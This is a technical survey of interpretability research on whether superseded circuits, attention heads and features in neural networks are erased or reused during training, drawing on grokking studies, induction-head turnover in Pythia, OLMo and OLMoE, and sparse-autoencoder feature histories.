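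In Pythia 1B, by contrast, weight decay alone clears almost nothing. Even if the learning rate stayed at its peak, decay would take longer than the whole run to halve a weight, and the rate actually falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak. Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads appeared near step 16,000. A weight that lost its use at that point would still have 83 per cent of its size at the end of training. With a decay coefficient of 0.1, the value Ai2 lists for OLMo 1B, most of an unused weight would be gone by then. The same kind of head could therefore end up in different states in two similar models because of this one setting.

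A head's contribution fades faster than its individual weights. Its output depends on the product W_O · W_V, so if each matrix keeps 79 per cent of its size, the output keeps a little over 60 per cent. The weights that determine where the head attends shrink too, which makes its attention more even.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of sum, which they call cumulative weight decay, to estimate how long a training example affects a model. They put benchmark questions into the training data and compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on questions it had never seen. In OLMo 7B, four exposures to the questions raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average, and 25,000 further training steps removed 87 per cent of that gain. Forgetting was generally faster than cumulative weight decay alone would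 produce, because training on new text also changes the weights.

The figures in the table may also overstate how long a leftover lasts if its weights still take part in other computations. This does not apply to weights that receive no gradient. Forgetting an answer is weaker evidence that the components behind it are gone than it seems, because a model can lose the answer to a benchmark question while keeping every head that helped produce it.

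### Normalisation

In a language model, the size of a weight is also an unreliable guide to its effect. Before each block of heads or neurons, a normalisation layer rescales the residual stream. Pythia uses layer normalisation:

LN(x) = γ · (x − mean(x)) / sd(x) + β

Here x is the vector at one position, sd is the standard deviation of its entries, and γ and β are learned numbers, with a separate pair for each entry. If every contribution to x shrinks by half, the standard deviation also halves and the result stays the same. A head's influence therefore depends on its share of the stream. An old head whose output shrinks by a third loses no influence on later layers if everything else in the stream also shrinks by a third. It can also lose influence without any decay if the outputs of other components grow.

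So the size of a leftover's weights does not prove how much effect it has. In some networks trained on wrong labels, for example, leftovers have large weights but little effect.

### Memorising neurons in networks with wrong labels

The arithmetic above leaves out the gradient. Its effect is easier to see in a task where the old and new solutions are easy to tell apart. *To Grok or Not to Grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) creates such a task by training a network on modular addition problems, some with wrong answers. The network can learn these wrong answers only by memorising them. In a typical experiment, it trained on half of all possible pairs, and 35 per cent of those had random labels.

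Without weight decay, the network fitted nearly all of its training labels, right and wrong, and also answered nearly all test pairs correctly. Doshi and colleagues then sorted its neurons by how closely their weights resembled a single wave. If u₁, u₂, … are the sizes of the frequencies in a weight vector, the measure is

IPR = Σ u⁴ / (Σ u²)²

The inverse participation ratio, a quantity from physics, is 1 if the vector contains only one frequency and close to 0 if it contains many in equal amounts. The neurons fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low ratios. Removing neurons from the lowest ratio upward made the network forget the wrong labels while it still answered test pairs correctly. Removing them from the highest ratio downward ruined test accuracy, but the network still reproduced the wrong labels. The network therefore contained both memorising and generalising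 neurons, which could be separated by their ratios.

The training loss still depended on these memorising neurons, so they are not leftovers, which makes the effect of weight decay more surprising. With enough decay, the network first reached high accuracy on both training and test pairs. Its training accuracy then suddenly fell to about 65 per cent, the share of training labels that were correct, because it had unlearned the wrong labels and now gave the true answers to those problems.

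Weight decay removed a mechanism that was still in use, because the penalty on its weights exceeded the reduction in loss it provided. Under stronger decay, some networks generalised, but their accuracy then collapsed on both training and test pairs as all the weights shrank toward zero. Decay favours whatever lowers the loss most for its size, so it does not reliably spare what the network needs or remove what is no longer needed.

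Doshi and colleagues describe the memorising neurons as converted into generalising ones, and the definition of IPR supports this. Shrinking all of a neuron's weights by the same factor leaves its IPR unchanged, so neurons that merely faded would have stayed in the low-IPR group, but that group almost disappeared. The gradient must have changed the content of those neurons, unless decay left only a faint wave too weak to matter. The old mechanism disappeared, but its neurons probably became part of the generalising one, so the same event supports both the removal view and the reuse view.

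Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output using its average behaviour over a batch of examples, also stopped networks from reproducing the wrong labels, but the low-IPR neurons stayed. The network had learned small scaling factors for them and larger ones for the generalising neurons. Someone who looked only at the neurons' own weights would conclude that the memorising mechanism was intact, even though the scaling almost silenced it. Layer normalisation in a language model can't silence a head in quite this way, because its scaling factors apply to entries of the residual stream and many heads write to each entry.

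### Old and new solutions in the same neurons

The division between neurons is not always clean. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80 per cent of the training labels wrong. At 80 per cent, the networks did poorly on test pairs. Keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights, and the same frequency in its input weights, made test accuracy nearly perfect. The remaining frequencies mostly carried the memorised wrong labels.

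The networks had therefore learned the rule, although their outputs did not show it. Here the rule and the memorised labels shared neurons but differed in frequency. Liu and Lu also tried dividing the network by whole neurons, into those that generalise and those that memorise, but this recovered much less. They used a different activation function from the one Doshi and colleagues mainly studied, which may partly explain the difference.

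These networks trained for 200,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001 and a usual decay coefficient of 0.1. By the formula above, a weight without gradient support would have shrunk to about two billionths of its size. Both solutions survived because the gradient supported one for the correct labels and the other for the wrong ones. Long coexistence under weight decay therefore suggests that both parts still affect the training loss.

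A later mechanism can also depend on an earlier one. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit addition with 5 per cent of the answers wrong. By step 4,000 the network gave the true sum for nearly all of the mislabelled problems, and it began to memorise the wrong answers only after step 5,000, the reverse of the order seen in grokking.

The true sums didn't disappear from the network. Du and colleagues applied the final output matrix to the residual stream after earlier layers, to see what first digit the network would have given at that stage. On mislabelled problems, this was the true digit about 50 per cent of the time after the third of the four layers, and the memorised one about 10 per cent. After the last layer, these figures were about 0 and 100.

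Du and colleagues tested whether the memorised answers needed the general computation, using a second task with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?". To answer by reasoning, a network must first work out who the mentor is. Erasing the mentor's identity from the residual stream made the memorised wrong answers substantially less likely, even though a network that has memorised the answer to the whole question doesn't need to identify the mentor. The erasure did more harm to questions that required reasoning. Weight decay can't clear away the general mechanism in such a network, because correct examples need it and the memorised exceptions build on it.

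Ordinary text seems to produce the same kind of dependence. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained language models on short stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times each. Removing the neurons that held the repeated stories damaged the model's general ability more than removing those that held strings of random tokens.

In another experiment, Ghosal and colleagues reserved a set of neurons for the repeated stories and let only those stories change them. Contrary to their expectation, removing these neurons increasingly harmed predictions on new text as training continued, because the rest of the network had adapted to their presence. A network could come to depend on an old component in the same way, even if the component's original job no longer matters. The experiment does not show this for a superseded mechanism, though, because the repeated stories kept appearing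 during training.

### A long delay and an unfinished destination

The removal view attributes the delay in grokking to competition between a memorised solution and a general one. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) instead attributes it to the network's search for the right representation. The paper studies tasks whose answers come from a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Its main example is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network must output the single rearrangement equivalent to applying one and then the other.

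Each coordinate of an embedding for this task assigns a number to each of the 120 rearrangements, so it is a vector in a 120-dimensional space. Jeong and colleagues proved that the task's symmetry determines a small family of subspaces of this space, each made of "blocks" that act as frequencies. A suitable set of blocks must distinguish all the rearrangements from one another. The smallest suitable subspace, which they call the minimal right subspace, has 16 dimensions, and one can calculate it before training.

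In 20 ordinary runs, every network memorised its training pairs by step 390, but the median network did not generalise until step 64,050. When Jeong and colleagues confined the embeddings to the minimal right subspace, the median fell to step 150. When they used a random subspace of the same size, the network could not even fit its training set.

During the delay, the network relied heavily on a component that could not solve the task. Jeong and colleagues split the output scores into a part with the structure of the group and a remainder due to memorisation. At step 10,000, 96 per cent of the structured part came from the sign block, which records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps. Knowing this narrows the 120 possible answers to 60, so accuracy based on it alone can't exceed 1 in 60.

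The sign block did not have to shrink before the successful block could take over. Its absolute size stayed the same while the other block outgrew it. Weight decay was acting throughout, so the gradient was presumably still supporting the sign block. The sign block was also not strictly a superseded mechanism, because the memorising part determined the answers to the training pairs. The memorising part did reach zero, just as test accuracy began to rise sharply.

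At the end of training, the median network had 90.5 per cent of its embedding (measured by squared size) in the minimal right subspace. But eight of the 20 had only 33 to 58 per cent there and still reached perfect test accuracy, so a network doesn't have to remove everything else to generalise fully. It's less clear that the rest is left over from earlier training. Larger subspaces in the family also support exact solutions, so the networks may be using some of the embedding outside the minimal one. Ablating that part in the eight networks would help show whether they need it.

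Weight decay affected the speed of the search. Across two sets of runs that varied weight decay and gradient noise, the delay ranged from 45,700 to 137,600 steps, mostly because of weight decay. A network confined to the right subspace generalised even without weight decay. Weight decay therefore seems to help a network reach the general solution but to be unnecessary when the network starts in the right subspace. These results apply to tasks with a known group structure, and Jeong and colleagues have no equivalent subspace for language.

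### Weight decay can add parts

Continued weight decay can enlarge a finished solution rather than trim it. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for the "core" of a network, a small set of directions in its internal activity that is enough to do the task and without which performance falls to chance. Two-layer transformers learning addition modulo 53 formed compact cores when they grokked, around epoch 800. When Schiffman continued training to epoch 20,000 with weight decay on, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. They stayed compact if weight decay was switched off after grokking.

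The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, but more had to be removed before the network failed. The network had spread the same computation over many interchangeable frequencies, approaching the maximum of 26.

The reason lies in how weight decay counts cost. Let α_k be the strength of frequency k and ψ_k its contribution to separating right answers from wrong ones. The network needs a total separation of at least δ at the lowest cost:

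minimise Σ α_k² subject to Σ α_k · ψ_k ≥ δ

If two frequencies are equally useful, a network can use one at strength 1, for a weight decay penalty of 1, or both at strength ½, for a penalty of ¼ + ¼ = ½. The solution with the smallest penalty uses every available frequency in proportion to its usefulness. This corresponds to κ = 1 in Varma and colleagues' theorem on circuit efficiency, where every circuit keeps some strength.

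The argument assumes that the weight decay penalty on a frequency grows with the square of its strength and that different frequencies use nearly separate weights. Neither assumption has to hold in a real network. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed settled on five frequencies after 40,000 epochs, with a decay coefficient of 1. The two networks must differ in some way that the argument alone doesn't identify.

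Where spreading does occur, it makes leftovers harder to recognise. Removing one frequency from a redundant core changes little, so a frequency that was added late and contributes to the current computation could be mistaken for an inert remnant. Weight decay would maintain that redundancy, and no amount of extra training would remove it.

### The spectral account of a circuit's fate

*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) proposes a single theory to explain these outcomes. It starts from the network's most recent weight updates, typically 10 to 30, stacked as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly the weights have been moving in each of several directions. Usually one to three directions dominate. According to the theory, the size of the gap between their singular values and the rest indicates how stable those directions are.

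A circuit then has three possible fates:

- It survives if its gap stays large, the gradient continues to drive it, and the loss is sensitive enough to it to withstand weight decay.
- A phase transition destroys it if another direction becomes as strong, the gap closes and the two mix.
- Weight decay destroys it if the curvature of the loss in its direction is smaller than the decay coefficient. Xu takes this to be how memorising circuits die.

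Curvature here measures how steeply the loss rises as a weight moves away from its best value. A simple case shows what the last condition means. If the loss is (h/2) · (w − w*)², where h is the curvature and w* the best value, the gradient and weight decay balance at

w = w* · h / (h + λ)

A weight keeps 90 per cent of its best value if the loss curvature is nine times the decay coefficient, half if the two are equal, and 10 per cent if the curvature is a ninth of the coefficient. There is therefore no sharp cutoff below which decay removes a weight, and a weakly useful component settles at a low level and stays there.

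Xu calls the survival criterion a heuristic, and the experiments mainly test the link between the gap and grokking. Changes in the gap preceded grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay, while only one of 24 runs without it showed such an event. This is further evidence that weight decay matters for grokking, but the experiments don't track whether individual circuits disappear.

The theory is also hard to apply to leftovers because its matrix contains only recent changes to the weights. A circuit that has stopped changing drops out of the matrix even if all its weights are still in place, so an intact but silent mechanism would look the same as one that training had erased. Reuse has no separate category either, and would probably count as mixing at a phase transition.

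### When the later solution is more complex

In grokking, both solutions fit the training data and the later one needs smaller weights, so weight decay favours the switch. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studied a switch in the other direction. Each training sequence contained 16 examples, each with an input x (a list of eight numbers) and an output y = t · x plus a little noise. The hidden vector t stayed the same throughout a sequence, and a two-layer transformer had to predict each output from the examples before it.

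The hidden vectors came from a fixed list of M possibilities. One way to predict is ridge regression, which estimates t from the examples alone:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

Here X and Y collect the inputs and outputs seen so far, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. This works for any t. The other way is to memorise the list and average its entries, giving each entry t_m a weight proportional to

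exp(−Σ (y − t_m · x)² / 2σ²)

This listed-task method is more accurate on the training distribution, but it fails when t isn't on the list.

With lists of 16 to 128 vectors, the transformers first came to resemble ridge regression and then moved to the listed-task method. With 128 vectors, for instance, error on unlisted tasks was lowest at step 14,700 of 150,000 and rose afterwards. With 362 or more vectors, the transformers came close to ridge regression and stayed there.

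Carroll and colleagues explain the switch with a result from Bayesian statistics, in which the preferred solution after n examples is the one with the lowest value of

n · loss + c · log n

where c measures the solution's complexity. Suppose the listed-task method has a loss lower by 0.01 and a complexity higher by 10. The simpler solution wins until n reaches about 9,100, and the more accurate one wins after that. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, but the measured losses and complexities mostly changed with M as this explanation requires. The transformers with long lists, which never left ridge regression, fit less well, since the formula says that the more accurate solution should eventually win.

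| | Grokking on addition | In-context linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier solution | memorised table | ridge regression |
| Later solution | Fourier algorithm | listed-task method |
| Training loss after the switch | about the same | lower |
| Cost of the later solution | less weight | greater complexity |
| Weight decay in the experiments | strong | none |

Weight decay can't remove the old parts in the second case, because Carroll and colleagues set it to zero. The gradient will change any old part that makes the predictions worse, but only until that effect on the training sequences is gone. Training could remove the effect by shrinking the part, cancelling its output or rewriting it. Carroll and colleagues used the optimiser Adam, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so even a weight with tiny, noisy gradients can drift a long way. Only a weight with no gradient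 at all would stay exactly where it was.

Reuse seems mathematically possible. Multiplying out the square in the listed-task formula shows that the weights on the entries depend on the examples only through XᵀX and XᵀY, apart from a term that is the same for every entry. Ridge regression uses the same two quantities, so heads that gather them for the first method could serve the second with little change, and only the later steps would need replacing. Carroll and colleagues compared the transformers' predictions and did not trace circuits, so this is still a guess about where to look for reuse.

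These results count against one form of dormancy. If ridge regression had remained intact as a fallback, the trained transformers might have returned to it on unlisted tasks, much as some bracket-classifying networks judged unfamiliar strings by their first symbol. Instead, their error on unlisted tasks rose to the level expected from the listed-task method, so the old behaviour had disappeared even there, without any weight decay.

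Adding weight decay might not speed up the loss of ridge regression. If the listed-task method needs larger weights, decay would favour ridge regression and could delay or prevent the switch, though the complexity measure Carroll and colleagues use is not the same as weight size. A cleaner test would be to add decay only after the switch, then train the network on new tasks and measure how quickly ridge regression returns. If decay had been clearing away intact remnants, the network should relearn ridge regression more slowly than one trained without decay for the same number of steps.

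## What happens to early heads and features in language models?

Weight decay in Pythia 1B is too slow to remove an unused head. If an early head disappears or takes on a new role, the gradient must be causing much of that change. Researchers can't calculate the gradient's effect from published settings, so they have to track the heads from checkpoint to checkpoint.

### N-gram heads that change role

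Some of the most detailed histories of individual heads come from a two-layer, attention-only language model that Wang and colleagues studied. The model had eight heads per layer and about 3 million parameters, and it trained for about 50,000 steps on part of the Pile. It learned common pairs of tokens first, then longer n-grams. Previous-token heads formed next, followed by induction heads.

To find out what a head did, they replaced its output with its average output and recorded which predictions got worse. They then sorted the 1,000 worst-affected tokens by the kind of pattern that would have predicted them, such as an n-gram, a pair of brackets or an induction pattern. They compared the results at step 8,500 with those at the end of training. In the table, 0:7 means head 7 in layer 0, the first layer.

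| Head | Role at step 8,500 | Role at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0:1 | n-grams | previous-token head, especially in proper nouns |
| 0:4 | n-grams | previous-token head, especially in dates |
| 0:7 | n-grams, including the endings of words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transformation" | matching brackets, including nested ones |
| 0:0 | attending to earlier spaces; "years ago" | n-grams, especially phrases with prepositions |

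Some of the old n-grams moved to other heads. Head 0:7 had helped complete comparisons by predicting "an" after "more … th", and head 1:1 in the second layer took over this role. Head 1:0 took over "years ago", although it had no detectable role in that phrase at step 8,500. Head 0:0 still predicted "ago" at the end of training, but only where it completes a word such as "Santiago".

A previous-token head could plausibly start as an n-gram head. To predict the third token of a fixed sequence, an n-gram head has to attend from the second token to the first, so it already behaves like a previous-token head for those pairs. Training would then have to extend this attention to all tokens and change what the head passes on. But the order doesn't prove that the later role needed the earlier one. In the Omniglot network, the later strategy developed on nearly the same schedule when researchers blocked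 the earlier one.

Other first-layer n-gram heads, which had first memorised n-grams on their own, kept their type but came to support head 1:5, a second-layer head that closes brackets. Wang and colleagues replaced the first-layer n-gram heads' outputs with averages only in the input to head 1:5, which left their other effects unchanged. On nested brackets, this began to raise the loss at about the time when the researchers expected the heads to start working together. On simple brackets, the effect was small by the end of training.

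The list of worst-affected tokens can't show whether these heads have lost their old n-grams, since a head's n-grams could drop out of the top 1,000 simply because its effect on brackets had grown. A second measurement gives better evidence of loss. Wang and colleagues estimated how precisely a head's weights must be set to reproduce the predictions of a one-layer model, which can learn only simple patterns. This estimate fell in the first-layer n-gram heads once previous-token heads began to form, which suggests that the n-gram heads were losing information about simple n-grams.

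All the examples of n-grams moving between heads come from one training run. Three other runs produced similar curves for each type of head, but two of the four runs formed only one previous-token head and one induction head.

For larger models, the public checkpoints allow a partial answer at best. Xu classified the heads of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE by six attention patterns, but none identifies n-gram heads, so the results can't show whether the previous-token heads in those models began as n-gram heads. Pythia 1B would be a good model to check, because it had at least 30 previous-token heads by step 3,000 and EleutherAI published a dozen earlier checkpoints. OLMoE already had that many at its first published checkpoint after the start of training, so its published checkpoints can't show any earlier role those heads had.

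### Turnover among induction heads

Xu did follow induction heads through all three models, using eight to ten checkpoints of each. The test used 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens. Each contained a pair of tokens A and B and, later on, A again. An induction head should attend from the second A to B, so Xu gave each head a selectivity score:

selectivity = attention to B / average attention to the other positions

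A head counted as an induction head if it scored at least 50. Chance scores were much lower. When Xu measured attention in Pythia 1B to a random position instead of B, 99 per cent of scores were below 2.1 at each of five checkpoints.

The final induction heads appear early. All three models had two-thirds of them, or close to it, within 0.3 to 2 per cent of training. If researchers look only at the heads in the finished model and trace them backwards, the circuit therefore seems to form early and stay put. Xu instead tested every head afresh at each checkpoint, which also reveals heads that were strong at first and later dropped out. The measure of turnover is the Jaccard overlap:

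overlap = heads in both the early and final sets / heads in either set

The early set consists of every head that passes at the first checkpoint where any head passes. The counts below follow from Xu's overlaps and circuit sizes.

| Model | Early heads | Final heads | In both sets | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.29 |

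The overlaps are similar for different reasons. OLMo 1B lost no induction heads, and its overlap is low only because it gained two. Pythia 1B and OLMoE each lost three. The two strongest early heads in OLMoE fell from 165 to 3 and from 156 to 1, far below the threshold of 50. In Pythia 1B, head 5:7 started at 164, almost as high as the leading head, and fell to about the threshold. A head outside Pythia's early set reached 113, and one in OLMoE rose from 25 to 165.

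There are so few heads that counting Pythia's borderline head 5:7 as a final induction head would have changed the overlap to 0.5. Xu found that the overlaps stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30 to 100, so the finding of turnover doesn't depend on the exact cutoff. But each model comes from a single training run, and another run might lose different heads.

All three models continued to perform induction, but other heads replaced the ones that had carried it out earlier. This differs from grokking, where the network changes its method.

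By contrast, no head that became an attention sink ever stopped being one, and the number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia 1B, from 11 to 202 in OLMo 1B and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. Most sinks formed well after induction. In OLMo 1B, the first three induction heads had formed by 23 billion tokens, while the share of heads acting as sinks rose from 7 to 70 per cent between 117 billion and 264 billion tokens.

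All three heads that dropped out of Pythia 1B's induction circuit became sinks, but so did 58 per cent of the model's heads overall, including seven of the eight in layer 5, which contained the strongest of the three. Former induction heads may therefore be no more likely to become sinks than other heads in the same layers.

Weight decay could account for some of the lost selectivity. Attention depends exponentially on a head's scores, which depend on the product of its query and key weights. Over Pythia 1B's full run, decay alone could shrink those scores to about 62 per cent of their original size, which would reduce a selectivity of 164 to roughly 24. A faded pattern is therefore weak evidence that the gradient acted against it. But shrinkage can't explain why these heads came to attend to the first token 83 to 184 times as strongly as to an average one, so the gradient must have produced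 that new pattern.

### What the former induction heads still contribute

A head that no longer looks like an induction head can still help with induction. To test for this, Xu set groups of heads to zero and measured how often the model still predicted B on the random sequences. Xu compared each result with those from zeroing random heads in the same layers, drawn four to eight times. The z-scores below give the number of standard deviations between each result and the random average, so a large negative value means that zeroing the group reduced correct predictions more than zeroing random heads did.

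| Heads removed | Change in accuracy early on (points) | Change at the end (points) | z at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B: the three lost heads, now sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Pythia 1B: final induction heads | not given | −3.8 | −2.9 |
| OLMoE: the three lost heads | −10.3 | −4.0 | below 0 |
| OLMoE: head 6:1, lost, now a duplicate-token head | not given | −3.1 | −5.5 |
| OLMoE: head 10:2, lost, now a sink | not given | −0.3 | −1.1 |
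| OLMoE: induction heads that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 | below 0 |

In both models, removing the lost heads when the circuit first formed reduced induction performance by about ten percentage points. By the end of training, removing Pythia's three lost heads had no detectable effect on induction, while removing OLMoE's three still affected it. The models differ because their lost heads turned into different kinds of heads.

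A duplicate-token head attends from a token to an earlier copy of the same token. Two of OLMoE's lost heads became duplicate-token heads, and the third became a sink. Removing the sink had little effect, but removing head 6:1 caused a 3.1-point drop, even though its induction selectivity had fallen from 156 to 1. Xu's explanation is that finding the earlier copy is one step of induction, so the head stayed in the circuit but took on a different role.

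Head 3:15 in OLMoE supports this explanation. It was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint, and its induction selectivity never rose above 1. Removing it still caused a 3.2-point drop, compared with an average of about half a point for random heads in the same layer. A duplicate-token head could plausibly help by passing the position of the earlier copy to a later head, which could then attend to the token after it. All three of the OLMoE duplicate-token heads mentioned here are in earlier layers than head 9:8, whose selectivity rose to 165. The ablations show that these heads matter, but not how information passes between them.

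Head 6:1 is the best evidence for reuse in a large language model's induction circuit. It also shows that attention scores can mislead, because anyone who tracked only its induction selectivity would have wrongly concluded that it had left the circuit.

The final models were only about 4 to 5 per cent accurate on this task. A loss of 3.1 points is therefore most of the model's accuracy, which makes the result for head 6:1 more striking. The low accuracy also makes the null results less secure. A head with a small remaining role could easily go unnoticed, and one unlucky draw of random heads can shift accuracy by several points. Only OLMoE turned induction heads into duplicate-token heads, so we can't tell from these models whether its mixture-of-experts design is related to the change.

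Pythia's three lost heads seem to be inert for induction on random tokens. Xu's ablations scored only that task, so as attention sinks the heads might still affect ordinary text. They could also have kept their ability to copy tokens while no longer attending to the right ones. Forcing the old attention pattern back onto the heads and checking whether they copy the correct token would test this.

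### Two heads that resolve ambiguous words

In a smaller Pythia model, two heads changed in importance during training, but neither clearly stopped contributing. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models handle ambiguous nouns, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For 504 sentence pairs, they measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the noun, then calculated how much of the variation in human relatedness ratings these distances explained.

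Pythia 14M, the smallest model in the study, explained 15 per cent of the variation by the end of training. It had almost reached that level by step 2,000 of 143,000. Two heads in the same layer, 3:1 and 3:2, began attending from the noun to the word before it at about the time performance improved.

To test whether the heads mattered, Rivière and Trott set their query and key weights to zero at every checkpoint, which removes any learned preference for some tokens over others. In a second version, they restored the weights from step 1. Both versions hurt performance more than the same treatment of two other heads in the layer. Disabling head 3:1 hurt performance earlier in training, while disabling head 3:2 hurt it more later. Disabling both hurt it more consistently throughout. Rivière and Trott give this shift from 3:1 to 3:2 the preliminary label "passing the baton".

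Despite this result, head 3:1 may still have been useful. In every original test sentence, the informative word came immediately before the noun. When Rivière and Trott inserted a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb", head 3:2 attended mostly to "of". Of all the model's heads, only head 3:1 still attended to "friendly" as before. Attending to the previous token is enough for the original sentences, so head 3:1 could lose importance there and still be needed for the longer ones. The ablations covered only the original set because nobody had collected human ratings for the longer sentences. By the definitions used here, head 3:1 could be dormant, or merely less important on one narrow kind of familiar input.

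Pythia 410M gave a weaker result. Six heads attended to the informative word fairly reliably, even when it was further away or was a verb. Removing them had a tiny average effect across layers and none in the layer whose vectors best matched human ratings. With 384 heads, the model may have many ways to carry the same information. The lack of effect from removing a head in such a model is therefore poor evidence that the head has been superseded, since another head may be doing the same job alongside it.

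Nine further runs of Pythia 14M improved at about the same steps. The most attentive head developed in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the rest. Rivière and Trott measured performance and attention in these runs but didn't repeat the ablations, so the evidence that importance shifted between two heads comes from only one run.

### Features with long and short histories

An attention head can do several things at once, so part of it could be a leftover while the rest is in use. Researchers therefore also try to track smaller units called features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary:

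x ≈ b + Σ a_f · d_f

Here x is the model's vector at one token, b is a constant vector, d_f is the direction of feature f and a_f is how strongly that feature is active. Nearly all the a_f are zero for any one token. For example, a feature that is active on words like "However" at the start of a sentence might represent the beginning of a new point.

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of Pythia 160M and 410M, from step 0 to the end of training, in four layers of each model. Because separate autoencoders number their features differently, the researchers matched features between neighbouring checkpoints by comparing when they fired on the same 20,000 tokens, and accepted a match if the correlation was at least 0.5.

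Whether a feature survived depended heavily on how widely it fired, as measured by the entropy of its firing. The features at step 1,000 were divided into quarters by this entropy.

| Features at step 1,000 | Still present at the end, Pythia 160M | Still present at the end, Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Broadest quarter | 43% | 38% |
| Narrowest quarter | 0.6% | 0.4% |

These figures don't establish whether training removed the narrow early features or reused them. Nearly all of them disappeared by this measure, which is consistent with the removal view, but the method may exaggerate how many vanished. A feature counted as active if it fired on at least 100 of the 20,000 tokens, and a few changes among 100 firings can push a correlation below 0.5 more easily than the same changes among thousands. A feature that took on a new role would also lose its match, and would be recorded as one feature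 disappearing and another appearing, even if the same weights carried both.

Among the surviving features, Stecher and colleagues singled out those that kept their match in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, 51 in Pythia 160M and 49 in Pythia 410M. They removed all of these at once and compared the rise in loss with that from removing similar numbers of features from two other groups. The first group contained features that were as broad and in the same layers but had shorter histories, and the second contained narrow features. The table gives the rise in loss for each group, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. For scale, Pythia 160M's final loss was about 2.9.

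| Features removed | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but shorter-lived | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Long-lived features as a group are clearly in use, so age is not a sign that a feature is vestigial. Removing the group from Pythia 160M generally did more damage as training went on. In Pythia 410M, long-lived features matter much more than broad features with shorter histories. In Pythia 160M, the intervals for the two groups overlap, so the smaller model only weakly supports the idea that a long history makes a feature more important.

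Nearly all the measured importance of these long-lived features seems to come from a minority with no clear meaning. In Pythia 160M, 19 of the 51 long-lived features were of this kind, and many of them fired on broken characters or on fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. Removing those 19 alone raised the loss by 0.91, though the interval was very wide (0.06 to 2.55). Removing the other 32, which had meanings such as discourse markers and word endings, raised it by 0.001 (−0.31 to 0.17).

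The 32 readable features are the most interesting for the persistence view because they formed early, lasted for most of training and had no detectable effect when removed together. They would count as inert leftovers if they had once mattered, but Stecher and colleagues report no separate ablation of them at earlier checkpoints, so they may never have had much effect. The interval also does not rule out a modest effect from removing them, and the model may hold the same information in features outside the group.

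The long-lived features kept firing on much the same tokens from step 1,000 onward, but their directions changed a great deal. When Stecher and colleagues replaced each feature's direction in the finished Pythia 160M with its direction from step 1,000, loss rose by 0.96, slightly more than when they removed the features. They conclude that the tokens a feature fires on settle early, while its effect on later layers takes much longer to develop.

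This resembles reuse, with an old trigger producing a new output. A simpler explanation is that directions throughout the residual stream changed during training. A direction from step 1,000 would then have no meaningful effect on the later layers of the finished model, even if the feature had done the same job throughout. Comparing how much the long-lived features changed with how much the stream changed overall would help to decide between these explanations.

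### Early-decaying features in the unembedding matrix

Matching separate dictionaries is error-prone, and a crosscoder avoids it by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. Each feature keeps the same number throughout, while its direction and strength can change. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, applied this method to weights instead of activity. They examined the unembedding matrix, the final matrix that scores the possible next tokens. It has one row per token, and the crosscoder approximates the row for token v at checkpoint t as

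row(v, t) ≈ b(t) + Σ z(v, f) · D(f, t)

where b(t) is a constant for each checkpoint. The number z(v, f) says how much token v uses feature f and is the same at every checkpoint. D(f, t) is the feature's direction at checkpoint t, and its length measures the feature's strength. A cutoff drops a feature from a token's row at any checkpoint where its contribution is too small.

For Pythia 1B, He and colleagues fitted a dictionary of 24,576 features to 32 checkpoints, starting at step 0. They classed a feature as early-decaying if it reached at least half of its maximum strength by step 32, peaked by step 128, and was at least 30 per cent below its maximum from step 3,000 onward. Of the features, 24.1 per cent met all three conditions.

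The decay of these early features looks like direct evidence that a large early structure fades away. He et al. then fitted a new dictionary to the same model using only checkpoints from step 256 onward, and the early-decaying features almost vanished.

| Dictionary for Pythia 1B | Share of early-decaying features |
|---|---|
| Fitted from step 0 | 24.1% |
| The same dictionary, classified using only steps from 256 onward | 25.4% |
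| New dictionary fitted from step 256 onward | 0.02% |

The middle row shows that much of the decline in the original dictionary happens after step 256, where the new dictionary could have recorded it too. In Pythia 1B, features that peaked by step 128 still had at least 98 per cent of their strength on average at step 256, and 63 per cent at step 3,000. The new dictionary's later start therefore doesn't explain why it shows so little decline. The two dictionaries describe the same later weights differently, the original with thousands of decaying features and the new one with hardly any, so the decay is partly a product of how the dictionary divides up the weights.

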